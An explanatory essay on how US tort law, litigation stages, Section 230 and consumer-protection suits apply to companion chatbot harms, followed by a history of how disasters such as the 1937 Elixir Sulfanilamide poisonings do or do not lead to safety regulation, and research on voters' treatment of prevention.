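# Why AI safety rules usually follow harm, and how court rulings shape the duty of care of AI companies

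## Duty of care, product liability and the stages of a lawsuit

Safety rules for a new technology usually follow harm, and in the United States a lawsuit often comes between the two. Typically, a product injures someone, and that person or the family sues the company. A judge rules on whether the law allows such a claim. Then the company changes the product, or a legislature writes the duty into a statute, or both. Companion chatbots (chatbots built or used for continuing social or emotional conversation) have gone through much of this sequence since late 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) traced the interest in their safety partly to reports of psychological episodes and deaths. The steps can also happen out of order. By August 2026 several states required operators of companion chatbots to keep a protocol on suicide and self-harm, although, according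 to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), lawsuits over health-related AI had generally not yet produced a finding on the merits.

### Negligence

Most of these suits rest on tort law, the rules about compensation for wrongful injury. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case, so a family can sue over a product that no statute mentions. The most common claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care that a duty requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four things that a plaintiff must ordinarily prove, illustrated here with an invented case.

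A company called Larkspur sells a chatbot that plays the part of a friend. Ben, who is fifteen, talks to it every evening for three months, mostly about his weight. The chatbot praises him for skipping meals and suggests longer fasts. Ben collapses at school and spends two weeks in hospital, and his parents sue.

They must show that Larkspur owed Ben a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm him. Without a duty there is no negligence, however careless the company was. Duties also differ in strictness. A driver owes other people on the road reasonable care, while a doctor owes patients the care that is standard in the medical profession.

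The plaintiff must then show breach, meaning that Larkspur fell short of the care it owed. If its engineers saw the chatbot encourage fasting during testing and released it anyway, a jury could well find that careless.

To prove causation, the parents must first show that Ben would not have collapsed but for Larkspur's carelessness. Larkspur will answer that he was skipping meals before he downloaded the app. The parents must also show that the link is direct enough to justify liability. This typically limits a company's liability to injuries it could reasonably have anticipated, a requirement lawyers call foreseeability. A reasonable company would expect some teenagers to ask a chatbot friend about dieting, but not that a neighbor would drive into a fence while staring at Ben's ambulance.

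The last element is damage, an injury that the law recognizes. Two weeks in hospital plainly counts. Courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely economic losses, such as lost revenue.

### Strict product liability

Ben's parents would probably also sue under strict product liability, which makes a maker or seller liable for harm from a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution. They would need to prove that Larkspur was in the business of selling the product, that the product was defective when Larkspur sold it, and that the defect caused Ben's injury. One reason judges give for such a harsh rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, better than the customer can.

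A design defect is a flaw in a product's design rather than a fault in one copy of it. In November 2025, the parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California state court. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they alleged that ChatGPT was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that its risks outweighed the benefits of its design when safer alternatives were feasible. Those alternatives included ending conversations about self-harm and a stronger system for referring users in crisis to human help. The complaint was newly filed, and the law firm called its theories untested. Ben's parents would similarly argue that Larkspur could have built a chatbot that drops the friendly role when a child talks about starving himself.

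Failure to warn means not telling users about a danger that the maker knew or should have known about. Causation also matters here, because a warning prevents harm only if someone would have heeded it. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) notes that with children's products, the missing warning may be one that parents needed in order to step in. Ben's mother would testify that, if warned, she would have taken the app off his phone.

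Plaintiffs often plead both negligence and strict liability on the same facts, so one claim may survive if the other fails. The Shamblin family, for example, claimed negligent design and negligent failure to warn alongside its strict liability claims.

Strict liability applies only to products. Many courts used to count only tangible things, such as cars and drugs, as products, and treated software as a service or a way of conveying ideas. The Congressional Research Service describes more recent rulings that accepted some software as a product where the developer designed it, mass-marketed it and controlled the functions that allegedly caused the harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of a 14-year-old, a federal trial judge in Florida ruled in 2025 that an app was a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about what its characters expressed. On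 that reasoning, Ben's parents would have a stronger strict liability claim if they argued that Larkspur never checked his age than if they objected to the chatbot's compliments.

### What each stage of a case proves

A civil case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes the injury, explains how the defendant caused it and asks for money or an order to stop the conduct (U.S. Courts, *Civil Cases*). The complaint is not proof of these claims and has no binding legal force. This is easy to forget because complaints against AI companies often quote long chat excerpts, which news stories then repeat.

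Larkspur's first move would likely be a motion to dismiss, a request to end the case early. In California state courts, the equivalent is a demurrer. The judge does not weigh evidence at this stage. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a federal judge accepts the facts alleged in the complaint as true, but not bare legal conclusions, and decides whether those facts make a plausible claim. They must show "more than a sheer possibility" of unlawful conduct, but the claim need not be probable. Larkspur would therefore have to wait until a later stage to dispute how much Ben used the app.

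In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued in a motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

When a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the court has decided only that the law might give the plaintiff a remedy if the allegations are true. It has not found the defendant at fault. Rinkerman (2026) gives this caution about the *Garcia* ruling in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, and the same caution applies to much of what American judges have written about chatbots so far.

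If the case survives, discovery follows. Each side must give the other information, including documents, and witnesses answer lawyers' questions under oath. Ben's parents most want Larkspur's test results and internal messages, because what the company knew bears on breach, foreseeability and the duty to warn. Discovery only supplies evidence on these questions. Afterwards, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

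The two sides can settle at any point, and the National Women's Law Center's *Civil Litigation Process* notes that very few cases go to trial. A settlement is an agreement that binds the people who sign it and ordinarily contains no finding about who was right. The *Garcia* parties announced theirs in January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, so no jury tested the allegations the judge had assumed to be true.

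At trial the plaintiff must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely true than not. The jury decides whether Larkspur is responsible and how much it owes. Until the verdict, no one has found Larkspur at fault, and the verdict directly settles only the dispute between Larkspur and Ben's family. Another jury could reach the opposite verdict in a case involving the same chatbot and a different child.

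An appeal goes to a higher court, which reviews the trial court's legal rulings and does not hear the witnesses again. Its decision can bind people outside the case, because lower courts must follow the appeals court above them. Trial judges cannot bind one another, and the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent even "upon the same judge in a different case." State courts form separate systems, and Georgetown Law's *Which Court is Binding* (2025) explains that the rulings of federal trial and appeals courts do not bind them. Since negligence and product liability are mostly state law, the highest court of one state would normally have the final say on what Larkspur owed Ben. Judges in other states may draw on that ruling but are free to disagree.

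### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Online services have two usual defenses, either of which can end a case before a jury hears it. The first is Section 230, a federal statute from 1996 that appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and state-law claims that conflict with this rule fail. AOL used the statute in 1997 to escape liability for defamatory posts (Fortune, 2025). If Larkspur ran a forum and another user had urged Ben to fast, Section 230 would very probably protect the company.

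It is less clear whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's reply. The statute does not protect anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the content. Many courts ask whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out the arguments on both sides. A language model composes text, sometimes text that no one has written before, which makes its provider look like an author. On the other hand, the output depends on the user's prompt and other people's writing, and courts have protected search engines for suggesting search terms, which they generate in a comparable way.

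In August 2026 the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), still described the lower courts as divided. Two rulings that a federal judge in California issued on the same day in March 2026 suggest where the line on immunity might fall. Both suits were against Meta over fraudulent stock advertisements. The judge dismissed the one that blamed Facebook's algorithms for amplifying the ads, but refused immunity in the one that blamed Meta's generative AI for helping to write them. The law professor Eric Goldman covers both rulings in a blog post, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), whose full title adds that the plaintiffs "lose anyway." Without immunity, a company still gets to defend the case on its merits.

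Rulings are scarce partly because companies have not always raised the Section 230 defense. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT, the company did not invoke Section 230 and won under ordinary defamation law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* interprets this choice as a way to avoid the risk of a bad precedent. Plaintiffs also try to keep the statute out of the case, by attacking a product's design instead of its content. That approach succeeded in April 2026, when the highest court of Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims about Instagram's allegedly addictive design (Mealey's, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). The ruling binds Massachusetts courts, but it did not decide whether Instagram harmed anyone.

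A company can also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution. It would argue that the words are protected speech, whoever produced them, and that a court may not punish them with damages, whereas a Section 230 defense depends on the words belonging to somebody else. Character Technologies made the First Amendment argument in *Garcia*, comparing the case to failed lawsuits over music, films and video games. Plaintiffs usually respond, again, that they are suing over design.

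Whether a company can use both defenses is disputed. Some federal appeals judges have reasoned that if a platform's choice of posts is its own speech under the First Amendment, the choice cannot also count as someone else's content under Section 230. Calvert (2026), in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230*, says this reasoning confuses "two different realms of law." The problem looks harder for Larkspur than for a social network, because no other user wrote the sentences that Ben read.

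### When a state sues

A state attorney general can also take legal action against the same company under consumer protection law. Every state has a consumer protection statute against deceptive business practices, and many of these statutes also forbid unfair ones. The Congressional Research Service describes attorneys general as the primary enforcers, though many of these statutes also include a private right of action, which lets injured people sue over a breach.

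Ben's parents sue over the harm to Ben, so they must link his collapse to the chatbot, and any compensation goes to the family. The attorney general sues on behalf of the public and would focus on how Larkspur did business, such as whether it advertised the app as safe for teenagers when its own tests suggested otherwise. The state can generally make that case without proving what put Ben in hospital. It typically seeks a penalty or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

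A state attorney general can sue an AI company and push for new legislation at the same time. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general filed what the office called the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging deceptive practices and harm to Floridians. The attorney general has also pushed for a law that would heavily fine companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

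### Two kinds of safety framework

"Safety framework" can mean a law, such as a state statute on companion chatbots, which binds every company within its scope and carries the penalties the legislature chose. It can also mean a developer's own written policy on how it will test and restrict its systems, which the developer can usually rewrite. Such a policy may still matter in court. If Larkspur had promised in writing to test for advice on fasting and then skipped the tests, Ben's parents would show the jury that promise, and an attorney general might call it deceptive.

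Rules also differ in what triggers them. Reactive governance consists of rules or penalties imposed in response to harm that has already happened. A verdict for Ben's family or a statute passed because of his case would be an example.

Anticipatory governance means rules triggered by a forecast, a test result or a capability, before harm happens. A law that barred Larkspur from releasing any chatbot that failed a test on eating disorders would be an example, even if no child had yet fallen ill.

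Negligence and product liability law mainly respond to harm after it occurs, and some scholars see this as an advantage. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules about injury and fraud can handle technologies nobody foresaw, because judges extend them one case at a time. In Dickinson's view, legislators who act early have to guess how a technology will develop and may lock in the wrong rules.

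## How a harm becomes a rule, and why most harms do not

Dickinson worries about legislators who write rules too early, but most accounts of the origins of safety laws describe legislators who acted late. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, write that scholars commonly see new regulatory statutes as following crises, tragedies or scandals. Their examples include the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meat industry, which helped a federal food and drug law pass in 1906.

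Even if every safety law follows a serious harm, most serious harms may not lead to a law. Suppose a country has a hundred bad accidents in a decade and passes five safety laws, each after a different accident. The other ninety-five accidents lead to no law, and someone who studied only the laws would miss them.

### From incident to vote

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon gave an influential account of how problems get a government's attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes it as three streams of activity. These are the problems competing for officials' time, the proposals people put forward as solutions, and politics. Politics here means who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe about the public mood. A policy window is a period when the three streams come together,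 giving people with a proposal a real chance of getting it onto the agenda.

Statistics, or evidence that an existing program is failing, can bring a problem to officials' notice, but Kingdon thought that problems often also need "a little push." This may come from a disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, later defined the term more strictly. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it causes or reveals possible harm to an identifiable place or group of people. The public and policymakers also learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials have little chance to settle on an explanation before people start asking questions. Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell in advance whether a given disaster will change anything.

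Suppose a newspaper reports the collapse of Ben, the fifteen-year-old in the invented case above whose chatbot friend encouraged him to fast. Other papers pick the story up, and people argue about whose fault it was. If most of them blame Larkspur, a rule on chatbots looks like the obvious answer. If they decide that Ben had an eating disorder and his school missed it, the obvious answer is more school counselors, and people stop discussing Larkspur. DeLeo and colleagues explain that the way people define a problem after a disaster narrows the solutions they will consider. Even if most people blame Larkspur, a legislator still needs a bill to put forward and enough votes to pass it before the public loses interest.

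Public interest in a disaster may fade quickly. In 1972 Anthony Downs described a cycle in which people discover a problem with alarm, then lose interest as they learn what the solutions would cost. DeLeo and colleagues suggest that the opportunity to change policy lasts about as long as the public and the press follow the disaster and the recovery. A legislature that starts drafting after the accident may well finish too late, so it matters a great deal whether someone already has a draft.

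A single event is often not enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that windows for policy change tend to open after people have accumulated experience with the same problem, sometimes including experience from neighboring places. Some theorists also count important court rulings among the shocks that can change policy. On that view, a verdict against Larkspur might lead to a change even though Ben's collapse alone did not.

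### The sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937

The best-known American example is a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide. Sulfanilamide, the first of the sulfa drugs, worked remarkably well against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history published by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, and in September Massengill began shipping it nationwide.

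Diethylene glycol is a deadly poison. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, several of which had already reported it. Nobody at Massengill did either, and no law required them to. As Ballentine puts it, selling a toxic medicine was bad for business but legal.

Many of the victims were children with sore throats. Their kidneys failed, and they were ill for one to three weeks, in severe pain. Early counts of the dead varied, but Wax (1995), in *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, puts the total at 105.

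On October 11, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association about a number of deaths. The association's laboratory identified the solvent, and the association issued warnings through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths from a New York physician three days after the association did. By then Massengill had sent telegrams asking for the product back, but they didn't mention that it could kill, and the FDA insisted on a second, blunter round. Nearly all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search. One of them found a bottle on a patient's grave in South Carolina, where the family had followed local custom and left it with the dishes and spoons from the sickroom. The searchers recovered just over 234 of the 240 gallons, and the roughly six gallons they didn't recover had caused all the deaths.

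The agency had almost no legal basis for this. But federal law let it seize a product with a misleading label, and "elixir" implied that the liquid contained alcohol, which it did not, so the FDA made 25 seizures for misbranding. If Massengill had called the product a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to seize it. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, the recovery saved as many as 4,000 lives.

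An argument over blame followed. The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said that the company had met a legitimate demand and could not have foreseen the results. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he added. According to DeLeo and colleagues, if people accept that nobody could have predicted a disaster, they treat it as bad luck, and whoever was in charge escapes the blame. Massengill's argument was weak, given what the journals had already printed.

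Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, blamed the law as well. He complained that the agency had been forced to act on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding" and called for a statute requiring medicines to be safe when used as directed. He also listed other drugs that were hurting people. Dinitrophenol, which had been on sale for some years, was still blinding and killing some of its users. Cinchophen, which doctors often recommended for rheumatism, had caused fatal liver damage.

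Those injuries had exposed much the same gap in the law, but Congress had not closed it, most likely because the injuries built up slowly among patients with no obvious connection to one another. The elixir killed about a hundred people within weeks, and all of them had taken the same product from the same firm. Unlike the injuries from the older drugs, these deaths fit Birkland's definition almost exactly.

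### The bill that was already there

Congress was already considering a reform bill when the deaths began. Cavers, a law professor who had helped write the first version, recounts the bill's history in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. FDA officials, government lawyers and three outside advisers started drafting it in March 1933. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced it that June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

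The opposition was large and spread across the country, which made it hard to outvote. Makers of patent medicines disliked the agency's power to seize a product in many places at once. Publishers feared for their advertising revenue. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule federal limits on the lead and arsenic that insecticides left on fruit. The Federal Trade Commission, which regulated advertising and did not want to share the job, lobbied against part of the bill. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise on who would regulate advertising, and the bill died.

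Copeland tried again, and the Senate passed a new version in March 1937, six months before Massengill's first shipments. The House did not act on it that year.

After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill on new drugs. It would have barred companies from shipping a drug across state lines unless experts generally recognized it as safe or the Secretary of Agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House, and a House committee added it to the main bill. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938. From then on, a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

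### Did the deaths cause the law?

Wax gives the usual answer, that Congress passed the Act in reaction to the poisonings. Carpenter and Sin call this kind of explanation the "tragedy narrative" of regulation. In it, a dramatic event arouses the public, and the outcry pushes elected officials to regulate. It competes with capture theory, which holds that regulation tends to serve the industries it covers. Carpenter and Sin are somewhat suspicious of the tragedy narrative. They call it a "meta-narrative", and when they retell the familiar story of Ralph Nader's report, they write that it "purportedly" led to federal car safety rules.

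The history of the 1938 Act supports that suspicion, because some reform was coming anyway. Cavers thought that throughout the five years there was "seldom reason to doubt" that a new law would pass, and that the real fight was over how much it would contain. Industry lobbyists could perhaps have blocked the bill, but in his view they feared that consumers would then wonder what the companies had to hide, so they worked to narrow it instead.

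There is also little evidence of an aroused public. People certainly heard about the elixir, and at least one mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death and begged him to stop such sales, but few seem to have connected it with the bill. The *New York Times* apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

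The deaths did change the bill's content. Cavers doubted that any of the earlier versions would have prevented the disaster, although they would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the bottles. The drafters of 1933 had deliberately kept the agency in its existing role of catching violations after the event. Cavers thought Congress would not have accepted a general licensing system, but within a year of the poisonings it had accepted something close to one for new drugs.

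The lobbies conceded much less on questions unrelated to the elixir. In January 1938, three months after the deaths, the House voted to leave control of food and drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission and rejected heavier penalties for false advertisements. The apple growers won a new way to challenge regulations in court, though a conference committee weakened it. If public outrage had driven the whole bill, the lobbies would probably have lost more often.

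It is fairer to say that several years of work produced the law, and that the deaths gave it its most important clause and probably made it pass sooner. Ballentine comes close to this view, saying that the incident "hastened" the Act. People also had to use the deaths to argue for the law. The FDA could not legally spend money lobbying Congress, so it had assembled an exhibit of dangerous and fraudulent products it lacked the power to stop. A columnist named the exhibit the "Chamber of Horrors". Campbell therefore had an explanation ready when the elixir appeared. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's later history of the FDA, describes officials who repeatedly exploited such opportunities to extend the agency's influence. Outside government, national women's organizations kept campaigning after many liberals had given up on the bill because they thought it was hopelessly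 weakened.

### Exxon Valdez, and some events that led to less

The *Exxon Valdez* spill also came after years of argument over what to do. When the tanker ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, credits public outrage over the highly visible damage with breaking the deadlock. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, which, according to DeLeo and colleagues, substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

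The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was just as sudden but led to less. Birkland attributes this to the accident's intangible effects, with nothing like an oiled beach to photograph, and to the already highly polarized politics of nuclear power.

Polarization also helps explain why school shootings in the United States seldom lead to new policy, although they do terrible harm and get immediate, widespread attention. Attention to an issue this divided can lead to more argument and no new law because, DeLeo and colleagues argue, each side responds by flooding the debate with its own account of the problem, partly to keep the other side's account off the agenda.

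A disaster can also lead to a rule that has little to do with what went wrong. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles disaster relief, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), argues that the attacks gave no reason for this move. The emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had gone reasonably well under terrible conditions. Birkland places the failures in areas such as intelligence gathering, and argues that the new emphasis on terrorism left the country less able to cope with natural disasters. Counting the laws passed after disasters therefore overstates how much governments learn.

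### What happens after most disasters

All of these are single cases, chosen because they are interesting. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead used a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazard events between 1970 and 2011 to work out what was normal for each country. It then tested whether countries that had an unusually bad time between 2007 and 2011 went on to improve their policies more than the others did.

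The policy data covered 85 countries from 2007 to 2015. Under the Hyogo Framework for Action, a United Nations agreement, governments rated their own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 activities meant to reduce disaster risk. The researchers subtracted each country's average score for the first half of the period from its average for the second.

Countries with worse disasters did not report more progress on policy. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative, whether the researchers measured disasters by number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. It stayed that way when they accounted for national income, the type of hazard and each country's starting score. About three quarters of the countries reported some progress over the period.

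The averages hide some large differences. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both suffered economic losses several times their long-term average. Chile reported the second-largest improvement of the 85 countries. Japan reported no change, although its losses included the 2011 tsunami and the Fukushima nuclear disaster.

The study is good evidence that more harm does not generally bring more policy, but weaker evidence about whether a single shocking event sometimes brings a law. One new statute would barely change an average over 22 activities, so the study could easily have missed a country's own version of the Oil Pollution Act. The database also includes any event that killed at least ten people or affected a hundred, and many of those would not count as rare in Birkland's sense. A smaller problem is that governments graded themselves and no outside body checked the grades, although they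 had little to gain by cheating, since no money depended on the scores.

A later study, *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), looked at cities, where voters can reach the people in charge more easily. It matched 673 disasters with 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019, such as flood defenses and early warning systems. Overall, the number and severity of disasters again made only a limited difference. Deaths had either no detectable effect or a weak negative one.

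Economic losses mattered more. Larger losses went with more protective measures, but only in countries with stable politics and governments that value merit. Cities also did more after recent disasters than after older ones, which fits the idea that the window for action is short. They tended to prepare for the kind of disaster they had just had. Where disasters were more frequent, cities took fewer measures against hazards they had not recently experienced.

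Both studies measured what governments did, not whether it worked. *Assessing the myth of disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mondino and colleagues, 2024) examined death rates in 23 of the world's most flood-prone countries and found that they had rarely fallen after a country's deadliest floods.

The case histories and the counts probably disagree mainly because of a selection effect, in which the way people pick examples distorts what the examples show. Earlier research on disasters and policy consisted mostly of single cases or small groups of them, as Nohrstedt and colleagues point out in the 2021 study. A disaster that led to a law is an obvious case to choose. It also stays in memory, because anyone who explains the law has to explain the disaster. The FDA tells the elixir story on its website as part of the history of its powers, but it has much less reason to remind the public of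 cinchophen. In the invented country with a hundred accidents and five laws, textbooks would cover the five accidents behind the laws, and most students would conclude that accidents lead to laws.

### Which harms lead to rules

The cases suggest that a harm is more likely to lead to a rule if people can blame someone for it, if an organized group takes it up and if somebody has already drafted a suitable rule. These conditions come largely from famous successes, so the selection effect applies to them too, but the cases that led to less regulation help make them more precise.

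Blame is most useful to reformers when it falls on someone outside the government. A member of Congress could attack Massengill or Exxon without admitting to a mistake. Nohrstedt and colleagues note in their study of cities that officials under attack often become defensive and try to pass the blame along, and then learn less. The blame also has to fall on a problem that a rule could address. If Campbell had blamed the elixir entirely on one careless chemist, Congress would have had little to fix.

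An organized group helps keep a proposal under consideration before and after the harm is in the news, as the women's organizations did in the 1930s. But there are organized groups on every side of the debate over school shootings, and the result is usually stalemate. The outcome seems to depend on whether opponents are willing to block any law at all. The drug companies were better organized than the consumers, but they were still prepared to accept some kind of law.

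The existing bill did not have to be complete before the poisonings. It had no new-drug clause, and Copeland introduced one that same autumn. The clause became law as a few paragraphs in the much larger bill, which had already been through years of hearings. The clause might have passed alone, since the Senate approved Copeland's short version without debate, but the House never had to decide whether to pass it separately.

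The findings on natural hazards apply only partly to harmful products. A government that wants better flood defenses generally has to pay for them, often while it is also paying to rebuild. With a product, a legislature can order the manufacturer to run safety tests and make it pay most of the cost. Injured people can also sue, which gives the public a named defendant and can keep an injury in the news much longer than a flood. For these reasons, a larger share of product harms may lead to rules, but none of the Nohrstedt studies counted product harms, so they don't measure how much larger.

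The weak link between deaths and policy probably holds for products as well as natural disasters. Like repeated floods, dinitrophenol and cinchophen killed people for years without leading to a law. Unlike a storm, a product also has a manufacturer that will usually oppose the rule and will still employ lobbyists after the public has stopped paying attention.

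## Why lawmakers and companies seldom act first

The history of the 1938 drug law suggests that lawmakers can wait years to pass a bill that has already been drafted. Voters may not reward them for preventing harm, and lawmakers may know too little about a new technology to regulate it. The companies that would pay for a rule can also organize more easily than the people it would protect. Companies have their own reasons not to act first, too. These obstacles are relevant to SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes before any had happened, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

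### Do voters reward prevention?

The best-known evidence that they don't comes from Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009). Healy and Malhotra combined records of federal disaster spending, damage from natural hazards and votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 for almost every US county. They counted money paid out after a disaster, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, as relief, and money spent beforehand, on flood control for example, as preparedness. Their statistical model compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so places that always flood or always vote Republican would not distort the result.

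When disaster relief spending in a county rose, the president's party did better there at the next election. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of almost 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

That balance was probably a mistake, because preparedness spending saved more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.1 percent. Because damage was far larger than spending, the extra 1 percent cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or more than $7 for each dollar. Flood defenses wear out but keep preventing damage in later years, and when the researchers included those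 years, they estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar.

The $15 is an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and the next project it funded would probably save less. The standard error in the paper is also wide enough to be compatible with a total saving of anywhere from about $3 to $27, although even $3 would be a good return.

Voters responded to disaster relief paid directly to individuals, but not to shared relief such as clearing debris, or to spending on preparedness. A farmer who gets a check knows what the government did, whereas a family whose house stayed dry can't easily tell whether the levee saved it. Voters don't seem to think only about the present, since relief paid in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief spread over three years, and preparedness won no votes in either case. Confusion over who deserved the credit is probably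 not the explanation either, because voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term.

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that rational voters could behave this way. In its mathematical model, politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Suppose a mayor proposes a $50 million flood wall. An honest mayor would build it only if a serious flood were likely, but a corrupt one would build it anyway because a friend owns the concrete company. Voters can't check the risk of a flood, so the proposal itself makes them suspicious of the mayor. They keep re-electing mayors who they know spend too little, and they would punish one who spent more.

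In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, Hartmann (2023) tested a related idea in southern Malawi, where severe floods come almost every year. People chose between imaginary candidates with different records. They gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but they valued preparedness about as much as relief when they learned that it had worked. Hartmann found no sign that corruption explained their doubts about preparedness. Voters' uncertainty seems to matter, though perhaps not for the reason in Gailmard and Patty's model.

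Other researchers doubt that voters oppose prevention. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Participants who had read nothing about the benefits of preparing gave preparedness a median of about $48 million. The federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness. Some participants first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and on average they gave preparedness about $5 million more. Having lived through a disaster made no difference, which counts against the idea that disasters teach their victims to want prevention.

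Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed both state legislators and the public. The public cared equally about preparedness and relief, but legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters on preparedness than on relief. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, found even stronger public support for prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors, and spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, even though respondents were told that the money came from higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. In real referendums that state legislatures put on the ballot, voters approved 82 percent of disaster preparedness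 measures, compared with 75 percent of measures on all subjects. The difference means little because there were only 11 preparedness measures, but voters clearly weren't hostile to them.

These surveys are compatible with the election results because survey respondents learn what a governor spent on prevention, which voters seldom do in ordinary life. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want to reward prevention but rarely hear about it. Legislators who believe that voters don't care will also be slow to act, even if that belief is wrong. However, none of these studies included questions about AI, and people can picture a flood much more easily than a kind of failure that has never happened.

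### The Collingridge dilemma

Lawmakers may also hold back because they don't know what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it fairly easily, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, "control has become costly and slow". *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes this passage, then argues that the dilemma is not a real one.

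*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why a technology's harms are hard to foresee early and hard to control later. Many effects of a technology appear only after companies have sold it widely and people have changed their habits around it. By then it also has owners, workers and customers who want to keep it. Collingridge based his account of this problem partly on the history of the car. Early regulators could perhaps have insisted on a cleaner engine, but they had little reason to expect smog. By the time the smog was visible, millions of people needed their cars to get to work.

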